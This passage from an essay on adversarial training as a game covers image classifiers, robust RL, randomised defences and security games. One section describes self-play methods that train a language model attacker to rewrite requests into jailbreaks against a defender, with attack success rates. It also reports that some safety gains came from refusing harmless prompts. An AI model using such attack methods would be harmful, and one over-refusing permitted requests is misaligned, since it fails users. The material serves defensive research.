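Robey and colleagues conclude that training on cross-entropy attacks gives no guarantee of robustness. This seems too strong. A learner that could find the highest cross-entropy within the budget would have an upper bound on the loss under every allowed attack, including those that cause errors. A network that keeps its worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 on an image therefore classifies every allowed version of the image correctly. But the bound can be very loose. In the 1,000-class example it is 6.5, although the only image that causes an error has a loss of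 0.69, so the learner may use much of its capacity to reduce losses on images it already classifies correctly.

### One attack for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a loss that does track errors. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The attacker looks for the perturbation η that gives some wrong class the largest lead over the right one, and the learner minimises cross-entropy on the result:

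$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

The attack causes an error if the largest lead is positive, and no attack within the budget can cause one if it is negative. The attacker can pursue errors directly while still using gradients. In the 1,000-class example, the difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The highest-scoring wrong class therefore has a lead of −0.41 on image A and 0.002 on image B, so this attacker picks B.

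The players now have different losses, so the game is formally non-zero-sum, but they still want opposite things because each player's loss is a different substitute for the same errors. Brückner and Scheffer's spammer had its own loss for another reason: it cared about delivery and not about the filter's errors.

The resulting attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. Set up a separate perturbation of the image for each wrong class.
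2. For each class, take a gradient step that increases that class's lead, and pull the perturbation back if it has left the budget.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Compare the leads and keep the perturbation with the largest.

BETA adversarial training follows the same loop as ordinary adversarial training, with BETA in place of PGD. The learner still reduces cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

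The weight update again treats the perturbation as fixed, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, because the attack does not maximise the loss that the learner is reducing. Changing the weights also changes the attack, which can raise or lower the learner's cross-entropy. BETA training ignores this effect, so it does not follow the gradient of the bilevel problem that Robey and colleagues formulated. If training converges, the attack is a best response to the network, and no small change to the weights reduces the learner's loss against that fixed attack. These are conditions for a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm is closer to simultaneous play than to the learner-first game it comes from.

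### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues tested BETA as a measure of robustness by running it for 30 steps on nine leading networks from RobustBench. It was almost as strong an attack as AutoAttack and about five times faster on average. The robust accuracy it found was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's on every network, a difference of at most 17 of the 10,000 test images. One of AutoAttack's four components, which also targets individual wrong classes, matched or beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The results therefore support attacking wrong classes one at a time, but they don't show that BETA is the best way to do it.

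Robey and colleagues compared training methods on a smaller network, ResNet-18, at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy at two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), the one that did best on held-out images and the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | BETA attack, best | BETA attack, last | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
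| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 40.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.54% | 44.36% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 46.91% | 45.90% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

By the end of training, the PGD-trained network had lost 3.4 points of accuracy under BETA and 1.7 under APGD. The network trained with 10-step BETA had lost about 0.2 under either attack. The APGD figure probably understates the PGD-trained network's decline, because plain 40-step PGD reduced its last checkpoint's accuracy to 39.45%.

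A learner doesn't have to use the last checkpoint, though, and the methods' best checkpoints differed little. Under APGD, the two 10-step methods were 0.04 points apart. BETA training led by 0.9 points under the BETA attack, which it was trained against, and classified more unaltered images correctly, 85.37% compared with 83.71%. With 20 steps, BETA training reached 45.27% under APGD, but MART, an earlier variant of adversarial training, reached 45.00% with 10.

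BETA training also takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, each step of the attack updates nine perturbations, while PGD updates one. With 1,000 classes, where a cross-entropy attacker can make its largest errors, BETA would have to update 999.

### What causes robust overfitting?

The decline of the PGD-trained network is an example of robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learner first cuts the learning rate (the size of its steps on the weights), then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Robey and colleagues blame the shared cross-entropy loss, because BETA training largely avoids the problem.

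Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to the cut in the learning rate. They used ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with cross-entropy for both players. Robust overfitting did not occur when they never cut the learning rate. When they did cut it, overfitting began at the cut, regardless of when they made it, and larger cuts made it worse. Both players had the same loss in every run, including those without overfitting, so a shared loss is not enough to cause it.

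They attribute this to smaller steps letting the network memorise the attacks on its training images. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a cat that makes the network predict "dog". With large steps, the network can't fit many such images. With smaller steps it can, but it does so by learning that the pattern, which used to be reliable evidence of a dog, sometimes means "cat". At test time, an attacker can then add the same pattern to a picture of a dog and get the prediction "cat".

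Wang and colleagues tested several predictions of this account. They collected attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 (after 60 passes through the data). The network got most of these right after the learning rate was cut, but without a cut it still got fewer than a quarter right much later in training. The account also predicts which test errors should increase. If attacks on training images often made the network mistake cats for dogs before the cut, attacks on test images should make it mistake dogs for cats more often afterward. They found that the correlation between these two kinds of error grew steadily after the cut and was almost absent without one.

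This evidence is more direct than that of Robey and colleagues because it comes from changing the suspected cause while keeping the loss the same. But it doesn't explain why BETA training succeeds. BETA may simply provide a stronger opponent. Wang and colleagues describe overfitting as an imbalance between the players, and their remedies include a stronger attacker and a smaller cut in the learning rate, both of which keep the shared loss. Their combined method showed almost no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

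Ten steps of BETA on CIFAR-10 use 90 attack gradients per image, compared with 10 for the PGD training in the table. Robey and colleagues also tried PGD with 20 steps, which still uses far fewer gradients than BETA. A fairer test would train a network against 10-step cross-entropy attacks from nine starting points. If robust overfitting disappeared, the extra computation would probably explain BETA's success. If it remained, the case for giving the attacker a separate loss would be much stronger.

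### An adversary that keeps the task solvable

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To make the agent robust, a researcher can train it in a simulator where an adversary controls some conditions, such as friction or the behaviour of other cars. In the usual zero-sum version, the adversary receives the negative of the agent's total reward, or return. The adversary may then make the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from it. If the adversary can hold every policy to the lowest return, all policies have the same worst case, so the minimax criterion cannot distinguish between them.

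Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give the adversary a reason to keep the task solvable. Their model, RRL-Stack, makes the agent the leader. The agent chooses a policy θ to maximise its expected return $R(\theta,\psi)$, knowing that the adversary will respond with the conditions ψ that maximise

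$$-\alpha R(\theta,\psi)+(1-\alpha)V^*(\psi).$$

$V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return any agent could get under those conditions. Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent in the same environment. The game is zero-sum at α = 1, while at α = 0.5 the adversary maximises the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own.

Suppose the adversary has three environments to choose from. The last three columns show its payoff for each.

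| Environment | Agent's return | Best possible return | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hard | 3 | 8 | −3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum adversary picks the impossible environment, and an adversary with α = 0 picks the easy one. For any α between 0.25 and about 0.73, the adversary picks the hard environment, where the agent has the most to learn. Once the agent masters that environment, its regret there falls, and the adversary has to look for a new weakness.

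Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway, where the agent had to merge from a ramp and the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The zero-sum adversary soon learned to block the lane. After about 20 training iterations, the agent was getting the lowest possible reward and just drove to the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and then move straight into the far lane, away from the other car. When tested against cars of varying aggressiveness, it earned more on average than both the zero-sum agent and an agent trained without an adversary.

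The motorway test changed both the payoffs and the learning algorithm, because the RRL-Stack agent also anticipated the adversary's response when it updated its policy. Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a second task, landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late. With the learning algorithm held fixed, the agent was robust at α = 0.4 and 0.5, too cautious at 0.6 and 1, and not robust at 0. The agent was therefore overcautious with zero-sum payoffs (α = 1) even though the learner moved first. When they fixed α at 0.5 and varied the algorithm, anticipating the adversary's response mainly made training more stable and the results less variable. In this task, at least, the payoffs determined how cautious the agent became.

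The range of good values for α is narrow, since 0.6 was already too high. Huang and colleagues also give a method for tuning α during training, which did about as well as the best fixed values. The adversary in this model is a training partner and does not represent a real opponent, since a hostile driver would not care whether the task stays solvable. The resulting agent has no minimax guarantee, but that guarantee was of no use in the motorway task.

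### Zero-sum self-play for language models

Developers of language models face a similar contest with users who try to get harmful answers. They usually collect prompts that have worked, train the model to handle them, and then look for new ones. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning present methods that train an attacker and a defender together instead, but the papers differ on whether the game should be zero-sum.

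Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a zero-sum game in which one language model plays both roles. The attacker receives a request, either harmful or harmless but suspicious-looking, and rewrites it. The defender answers the new version. A separate classifier then judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender gains from avoiding harm, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker's main reward is the exact negative of the defender's. The core of the game is

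$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\text{prompt},\text{answer})\,],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one.

Liu and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's payoff to −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which yields at least 0, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

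The theorem does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the classifier judges a response safe. Training also includes rewards that are not zero-sum, for following the required format and for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues interpret these as limits on each player's strategies and say that the theorem still holds. But one limit they suggest, that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on. The proof would then have to assume that there is a defender that never refuses a harmless request and never gives a harmful answer, which is a much stronger assumption than that a defender can refuse everything.

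Their method, Self-RedTeam, improved safety in practice. When also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve answer quality, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public test set, down from 74.2%. On HarmBench, another test set, the rate fell from 13.1% to 6.4%. A defender trained only on fixed prompts, with the same conversation data, had rates of 50.5% and 8.4%. Adapting to a changing attacker therefore helped, though this comparison doesn't test whether the attacker's payoffs should be zero-sum. Conversation quality improved slightly on this model but declined on Llama 3.1.

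The changing defender also kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks relied on the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Swapping the rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a zero-sum attacker has too easy a task. If its reward is the negative of the defender's, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer to a harmless request nor a good way to deflect a harmful one. (To deflect is to offer safe, related information in place of what the user asked for.)

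Their alternative, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The defender should deflect harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, while the attacker tries to make it do the opposite. The table shows why this matters for a harmful request, using an illustrative score of 1 for success.

| Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
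| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, whereas the AdvGame attacker gains only if the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one.

The objection is weaker against the rewards that Liu and colleagues used. If their classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, then gibberish earns the defender the full reward and the attacker nothing on a harmless request, while on a harmful request the attacker still does better with a harmful answer than with gibberish. A zero-sum game can thus avoid the problem if the defender's reward distinguishes between the outcomes. But the defender still receives no penalty for useless answers to harmless requests, which may be one reason Liu and colleagues had to add ordinary conversations to preserve quality.

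Besides having different payoffs from Self-RedTeam, AdvGame uses a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one, whereas Self-RedTeam scores each answer separately. AdvGame also generates its training examples from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights. Paulus and colleagues tested the effect of these choices on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer in three test sets.

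| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, using separate scores (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version, attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Main version, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
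| Main version, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It did better on all three test sets, clearly so on WildJailbreak, but the two differ in both their payoffs and whether the attacker and defender share a model, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. On HarmBench and DAN, most of AdvGame's gain over Self-RedTeam came from moving from the GRPO version to the main version, which has the same payoffs. Without the moving average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three sets. These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but much weaker evidence for non-zero-sum payoffs.

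Some of the added safety came from refusing more. On harmless prompts that look suspicious, the main version of AdvGame complied 94.4% of the time with Qwen, against 98.4% for Self-RedTeam and 100% for the original model. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 69.9%, 72.8% and 98.8%. The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, because Paulus and colleagues trained that version themselves, and Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own. On Arena-Hard, one of two tests of conversation quality, AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam with both models. With Qwen, it scored 61.3, against 52.2 for Self-RedTeam and 55.5 for the original.

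AdvGame's advantage also held against two attacks that adapt to the model under test and write readable prompts. They succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. The advantage disappeared against a third adaptive attack, which produces unreadable text and succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame does not train against attacks of that kind, so its protection seems to depend on training on similar prompts.

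Paulus and colleagues also give a theoretical result that suggests the attacker's payoffs are less important. The defender can choose the best answer to each prompt separately, however often the attacker sends it, so a defender with unlimited capacity would end up with the same strategy against a zero-sum attacker as against any other. Similarly, the provider in the filter game did better with the aggressive filter whatever the spammer did. For a real model, the attacker's payoffs would matter mainly by determining which prompts the defender trains on.

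This argument assumes that the defender can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, but the defender sees only the attacker's version of the request. If a prompt could come from either kind of request, the best answer depends on how often each kind produces it. The defender should deflect a prompt that hides a harmful request nine times in ten, but may do better to answer one that hides a harmful request one time in a thousand. The attacker influences these proportions through the prompts it writes, and its payoffs affect which prompts it writes, so those payoffs can change even an ideal defender's answer to an ambiguous prompt.

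## Does moving first matter, and does randomising help?

A language model that receives an ambiguous prompt could choose at random between answering and deflecting, so that no wording works every time for an adversary. An image classifier could pick one of several networks at random for each image. Researchers disagree about whether randomising makes a learner more robust, and the disagreement is closely tied to who moves first.

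In a finite zero-sum game, the order of moves can matter only if a player cannot randomise. In other games, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, credit von Stengel and Zamir with the stronger result that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. It remains an open question how much a learner loses in practice by deploying one fixed classifier.

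### Three points on a line

The case for randomising is easiest to see in an example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021). Half the inputs have the label −1 and are at 0. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers: $f_1$ answers +1 to the left of −1/2, and $f_2$ answers +1 to the right of 1/2.

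Each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. The attacker moves the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and moves the −1 inputs to the left against $f_1$ and to the right against $f_2$. Each classifier's adversarial risk, its expected error when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, is therefore 1.

If the learner tosses a coin between $f_1$ and $f_2$ for each input, the attacker has to guess which way to move the −1 inputs, and it guesses wrong half the time. The +1 inputs are still always wrong, so the risk is

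$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34.$$

The attacker can also randomise. If it always moved the −1 inputs to the right, a learner who knew this would choose $f_1$ and cut its risk to 1/2. But if the attacker moves them left or right with equal probability, both classifiers have a risk of 3/4, and so does any mixture of them. The learner then can't get its risk below 3/4, even if it sees the attacker's strategy first.

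Meunier and colleagues prove that the two orders give the same value in much more general problems:

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))]=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))].$$

Here μ is the learner's distribution over classifiers θ, and $Q$ is any data distribution the attacker can produce by moving each input at most ε, possibly at random. The loss must be non-negative and bounded, and for each classifier it must be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The number of errors meets these conditions for an ordinary neural network if a tie counts as an error. The proof uses the linearity of the expected loss in μ and in $Q$, and the convexity and compactness of the attacker's set of possible distributions.

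The theorem guarantees an equilibrium to any desired accuracy, but an exact one only under further conditions, such as a finite set of classifiers.

Once the learner knows $Q$, a single classifier does as well as any mixture. A deterministic learner therefore loses exactly as much by moving first as it could gain by randomising, which is 1/4 in the example.

Meunier and colleagues show that this gap is zero if the classes are more than 2ε apart, because one deterministic classifier can then resist every attack. The gap is also zero when the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. This second case is of limited use, because earlier work they cite found that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the number of errors under attack.

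### A better classifier instead of a coin

In the three-point example, a classifier that always predicts +1 has an adversarial risk of only 1/2, because it gets every −1 input wrong and every +1 input right, whatever the attacker does. The learner could build it by moving the threshold of $f_2$ far enough to the left.

No classifier, randomised or not, can do better, because the attacker can make the two classes identical by moving all the +1 inputs to 0 and leaving the −1 inputs there. With all classifiers allowed, the value of the game is therefore 1/2, and the learner can reach it without randomising. The mixture had an advantage only because the learner was limited to two poor classifiers.

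Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this observation into a theorem for problems with two classes. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1. For any threshold α, one can build a deterministic classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers +1 exactly when $h(x)>\alpha$. Writing $R$ for adversarial risk, they show that

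$$R(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha).$$

For the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, $h$ is 1/2 at the outer points and 0 in the middle. With a threshold below 1/2, the new classifier answers +1 at the outer points and −1 in the middle, and its risk is 1. With a higher threshold, it always answers −1, and its risk is 1/2. The mixture's risk is the average of these two, 3/4, so the learner does better by using the higher threshold.

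The theorem holds because the thresholded classifiers are nested, so wherever one outputs +1, every classifier with a lower threshold does too. To attack a +1 input, the attacker makes $h$ as small as it can, and this one change fools every thresholded classifier that any available change could fool. Drawing a threshold at random therefore protects no better than the individual thresholds do on average, and the best single threshold does at least as well as that average. By contrast, the attacker needs different changes to fool $f_1$ and $f_2$ on the −1 inputs.

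Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this difference with the "matching penny gap". For each input, the gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each classifier, minus the largest share it can fool with a single change. The risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. In the example, the gap is 1/2 for the −1 inputs and zero for the others, so the average gap is 1/4 and the risk falls from 1 to 3/4. A mixture beats the best classifier in the set only if its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and that classifier's risk.

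The gap can be as large as 1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of linear classifiers. The attacker can fool any one of them, but each requires a move in a different direction, so a mixture spread evenly over all directions has zero risk. Their example has only one input, though, so a classifier that always outputs that input's label also has zero risk.

In a more natural example, with four points in a plane, the best single linear classifier has a risk of 1/3, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. Some deterministic classifier must match the mixture, but it is not linear. Randomising over finitely many classifiers cannot help if the learner's set already contains every classifier that can be formed by taking unions and intersections of the regions where its classifiers output +1.

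With two classes, then, randomising is a substitute for a richer set of classifiers, though it may take less computation. A weighted vote among ten networks can be at least as robust as a random draw from them, but the learner has to run all ten for every input, while the draw needs only one. The learner also has to choose the vote's weights and threshold well. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, construct a case in which averaging two classifiers gives a higher adversarial risk than using either alone, whereas the risk of a random draw is never higher than that of its worst member.

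### Three classes can make a coin necessary

Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, with one picture of each. The attacker can make any two of the pictures identical, but not all three. For each pair, a deterministic classifier must always give the same answer when it sees the identical picture. At most one animal can be the answer in both of its pairs, so the attacker can fool the classifier on the other two, and the risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two animals in each pair. It is then right at least half the time on every animal, so its risk is 1/2.

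This cannot happen with two classes, because two of any three pictures would have the same label and the classifier would not need to tell them apart. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example by Trillos and colleagues to show that their theorem fails with more than two classes, even when the learner can use any classifier. Randomising could therefore help on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but whether real images conflict in cycles like this is an empirical question. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study multiclass problems with discrete data.

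### Attackers who pay for each attempt

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, seem to contradict the two-class theorem. They also study two classes, and they prove that some mixture outperforms any given deterministic classifier. The difference is that their attacker pays for its attacks. The learner minimises, and the attacker maximises,

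$$R(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),$$

where $R(h,\varphi)$ is the error of classifier $h$ under the attack φ. The penalty Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker changes or the average distance it moves them, and λ is between 0 and 1.

Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. If the two classes are bell curves on a line, the attacker can push every input as far as possible towards the boundary. The same boundary is still best for the altered data, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

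With the penalty, the attacker changes only the inputs it can get across the boundary. Suppose it moves all the +1 inputs out of a strip just inside the +1 side. Since Pinot and colleagues assume that both classes occur everywhere, some −1 inputs remain in the strip, and the learner's best answer there is now −1. Changing its answer moves the boundary, so the attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game never has an equilibrium in which both players are deterministic.

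The penalty also explains why a mixture does better. Let λ be 0.2 and Ω be the share of inputs changed. An input that the attacker can always get misclassified adds 0.8 to the total, which is one error minus the penalty. Two inputs that it can get misclassified half the time add 0.3 each, or 0.6 together. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but the attacker incurs the penalty twice in the second. Because the game is zero-sum, the extra penalty counts as a gain for the learner. The two-class theorem does not apply, since it assumes that changes within the budget carry no penalty.

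A real mail provider benefits from a spammer's costs only if they deter the spammer from attacking. In a version of the three-point example, the attacker earns 1 for each error and loses 0.6 for each input it changes, while the learner cares only about errors. Against a deterministic classifier, every successful change earns the attacker a net 0.4, so it attacks wherever it can, and the learner's lowest possible risk is still 1/2. The learner reaches that risk by always giving the same answer, which leaves the attacker no reason to change anything.

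Now suppose the learner commits to a mixture of two classifiers. With probability 0.6 it uses the one that is right on all unaltered inputs, and with probability 0.4 it uses one that always answers −1. No change to an input raises the chance of an error by more than 0.6, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking. The learner gets every −1 input right and gets +1 inputs wrong 40% of the time, for a total error of 20%. Using the accurate classifier slightly less often would make the attacker strictly worse off for attacking, and would barely raise the learner's error.

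| Learner's position | Share of inputs changed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the best deterministic classifier | 0% | 50% |
| Moves simultaneously, in any Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Commits to the mixture | 0% | 20% |

The learner needs both to commit first and to randomise. If it moved simultaneously and expected no attacks, it would always use the accurate classifier, and attacking would be worthwhile again. Commitment helps here, as in the filter game, because both players prefer the outcome without an attack to some of the alternatives. The random thresholds in Dritsoula and colleagues' detection game also work against an attacker who weighs rewards against risks, and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) arrives at a similar defence.

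### Measured gains on images

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first by ordinary adversarial training and the second on attacks against the first, and they used the first 80% of the time. They report that the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the mixture classified 80% correctly, compared with 83% for the single network.

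The 55% figure is almost certainly too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network, which Pinot and colleagues trained by the same method, it would be right on 42% of the images. Even if the second network were right every time, the mixture's accuracy would be at most

$$0.8\times 42\%+0.2\times 100\%=53.6\%.$$

Their attack used the exact probabilities to compute the expected loss, but stronger attacks must have existed. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that later work found existing randomised ensembles to be more vulnerable than researchers had first claimed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the training methods of Pinot and Meunier inadequate, citing an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag.

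Meunier and colleagues report a much smaller gain. They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks against attacks on the whole mixture, and adjusted the probabilities during training. At ε = 8/255, every mixture beat a single network by more than one percentage point, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues say the computation required for the experiments made it hard to draw precise conclusions.

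Other choices could easily produce a difference of this size. When they trained five networks, the checkpoint that looked best under a 20-step attack had 45.3% robust accuracy under a stronger attack, while an earlier checkpoint had 47.6%. They also did not compare the mixtures with a single network given the same amount of computation.

Testing a mixture is harder than testing one network. Even for a mixture of linear classifiers, finding the best attack is NP-hard, so a weak attack can make randomising look better than it is. Training a mixture is also difficult. Xie, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) that Meunier's method for neural networks is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. They propose an alternative and prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of it converges to one.

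### Keeping the draw secret

A randomised defence does not require the learner to hide its networks. In the analysis by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the attacker knows every network and its probability, and can query the classifier as often as it likes. As in the filter game, the attacker must not know or influence which network is drawn for the input it is submitting, so the learner has to draw again for each input, after the attacker has chosen it.

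Fresh random draws help an attacker who can try again. Suppose an altered file gets past a randomised malware scanner half the time. An attacker who submits it five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. If a deterministic scanner catches the file, resubmitting it doesn't help. Adversarial risk measures the average error, which is a suitable measure for a spammer who sends millions of messages and cares about the share delivered, but a poor guide to the threat from an attacker who needs only one success.

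Some decisions also have to be consistent, since a bank can hardly approve or reject the same application at random. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making the random draws once, in advance, and using their majority vote on every input. To keep the fixed classifier's adversarial loss close to that of the randomised one, the number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. With enough draws, an attack that fools a random draw 30% of the time almost never fools the majority vote, but one that succeeds 60% of the time almost always does.

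### Patrols, and whether the same strategy works in either order

Airport police and air marshals don't always know whether attackers are watching when they choose a defence. Korzhyk and colleagues study this problem in security games, in which a defender assigns patrols to targets and an attacker strikes one of them. If the attacker strikes a target, having it covered helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs need not be zero-sum, because the two sides can value the targets differently.

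"Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games" proves that every optimal strategy for a defender who moves first is also part of a Nash equilibrium, provided that a patrol able to cover a set of targets could instead cover any subset of them alone. Police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each covers one target. Air marshals generally do not, because they have to fly complete tours.

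One of their examples shows why this matters. A single marshal can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never strikes target 3 or 4, so in simultaneous play the marshal always covers 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who moves first can do better by making target 1 more attractive. If the marshal covers 3 and 4 half the time, the attacker gets 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it strikes target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The defender would not do this in a Nash equilibrium, because nobody attacks targets 3 and 4.

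If the marshal could cover target 2 alone, the defender could do even better by always covering target 2 and covering target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would get 3 from either target, and the defender would get about 9.67 if the attacker chose target 1. This is also a Nash strategy, because a defender who expects an attack on target 2 can do no better than always cover it. But in that equilibrium the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. Under the theorem, the defender can safely use the same strategy whether or not it moves first, but its payoff may differ.

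The general argument is similar. Suppose a commitment gives the attacker more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to. The defender could then protect all the attacker's favourite targets a little better while keeping them the attacker's favourites, because the condition on patrols lets the defender adjust each target's protection separately. This would raise the defender's payoff, so the best commitment must hold the attacker to its lowest payoff. In security games, every strategy that does this is a Nash strategy.

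Classification has no general counterpart to this condition. Changing a network's weights to protect one input usually changes its answers on many others, so the learner cannot adjust each input's protection separately. More flexible classifiers would not fully solve the problem, because blocking a suspicious message also blocks legitimate mail that looks the same, whereas extra patrols never harm the defender. A spammer also alters many messages at once, and Korzhyk and colleagues found that their result often fails when an attacker can strike several targets.

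In two earlier examples, the order of play changes which model the learner should choose, so the result does not carry over. In the filter game, the learner's best commitment is to run the aggressive filter on half the messages, but its only Nash strategy is to run it on all of them. In the insurer example, the simultaneous game has no Nash equilibrium when misreporting is easy.

A condition on the payoffs can sometimes replace the one on patrols. Suppose the players' interests are opposed except for a cost that depends only on the learner's choice, like the cost of false alarms in Dritsoula and colleagues' detection game. Then the best commitment is a minimax strategy, and the order of moves makes no difference to a learner that can randomise. If the extra cost depends only on the attacker's choice, the order can matter a lot. In the three-point game with costly attacks, the 60/40 mixture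 is both the learner's best commitment and a Nash strategy, but the learner's error is 20% when it moves first and 50% when the players move simultaneously. In other games with costly attacks, the learner's strategy may also depend on the order, because a learner that moves first might give up some accuracy to deter more attacks.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

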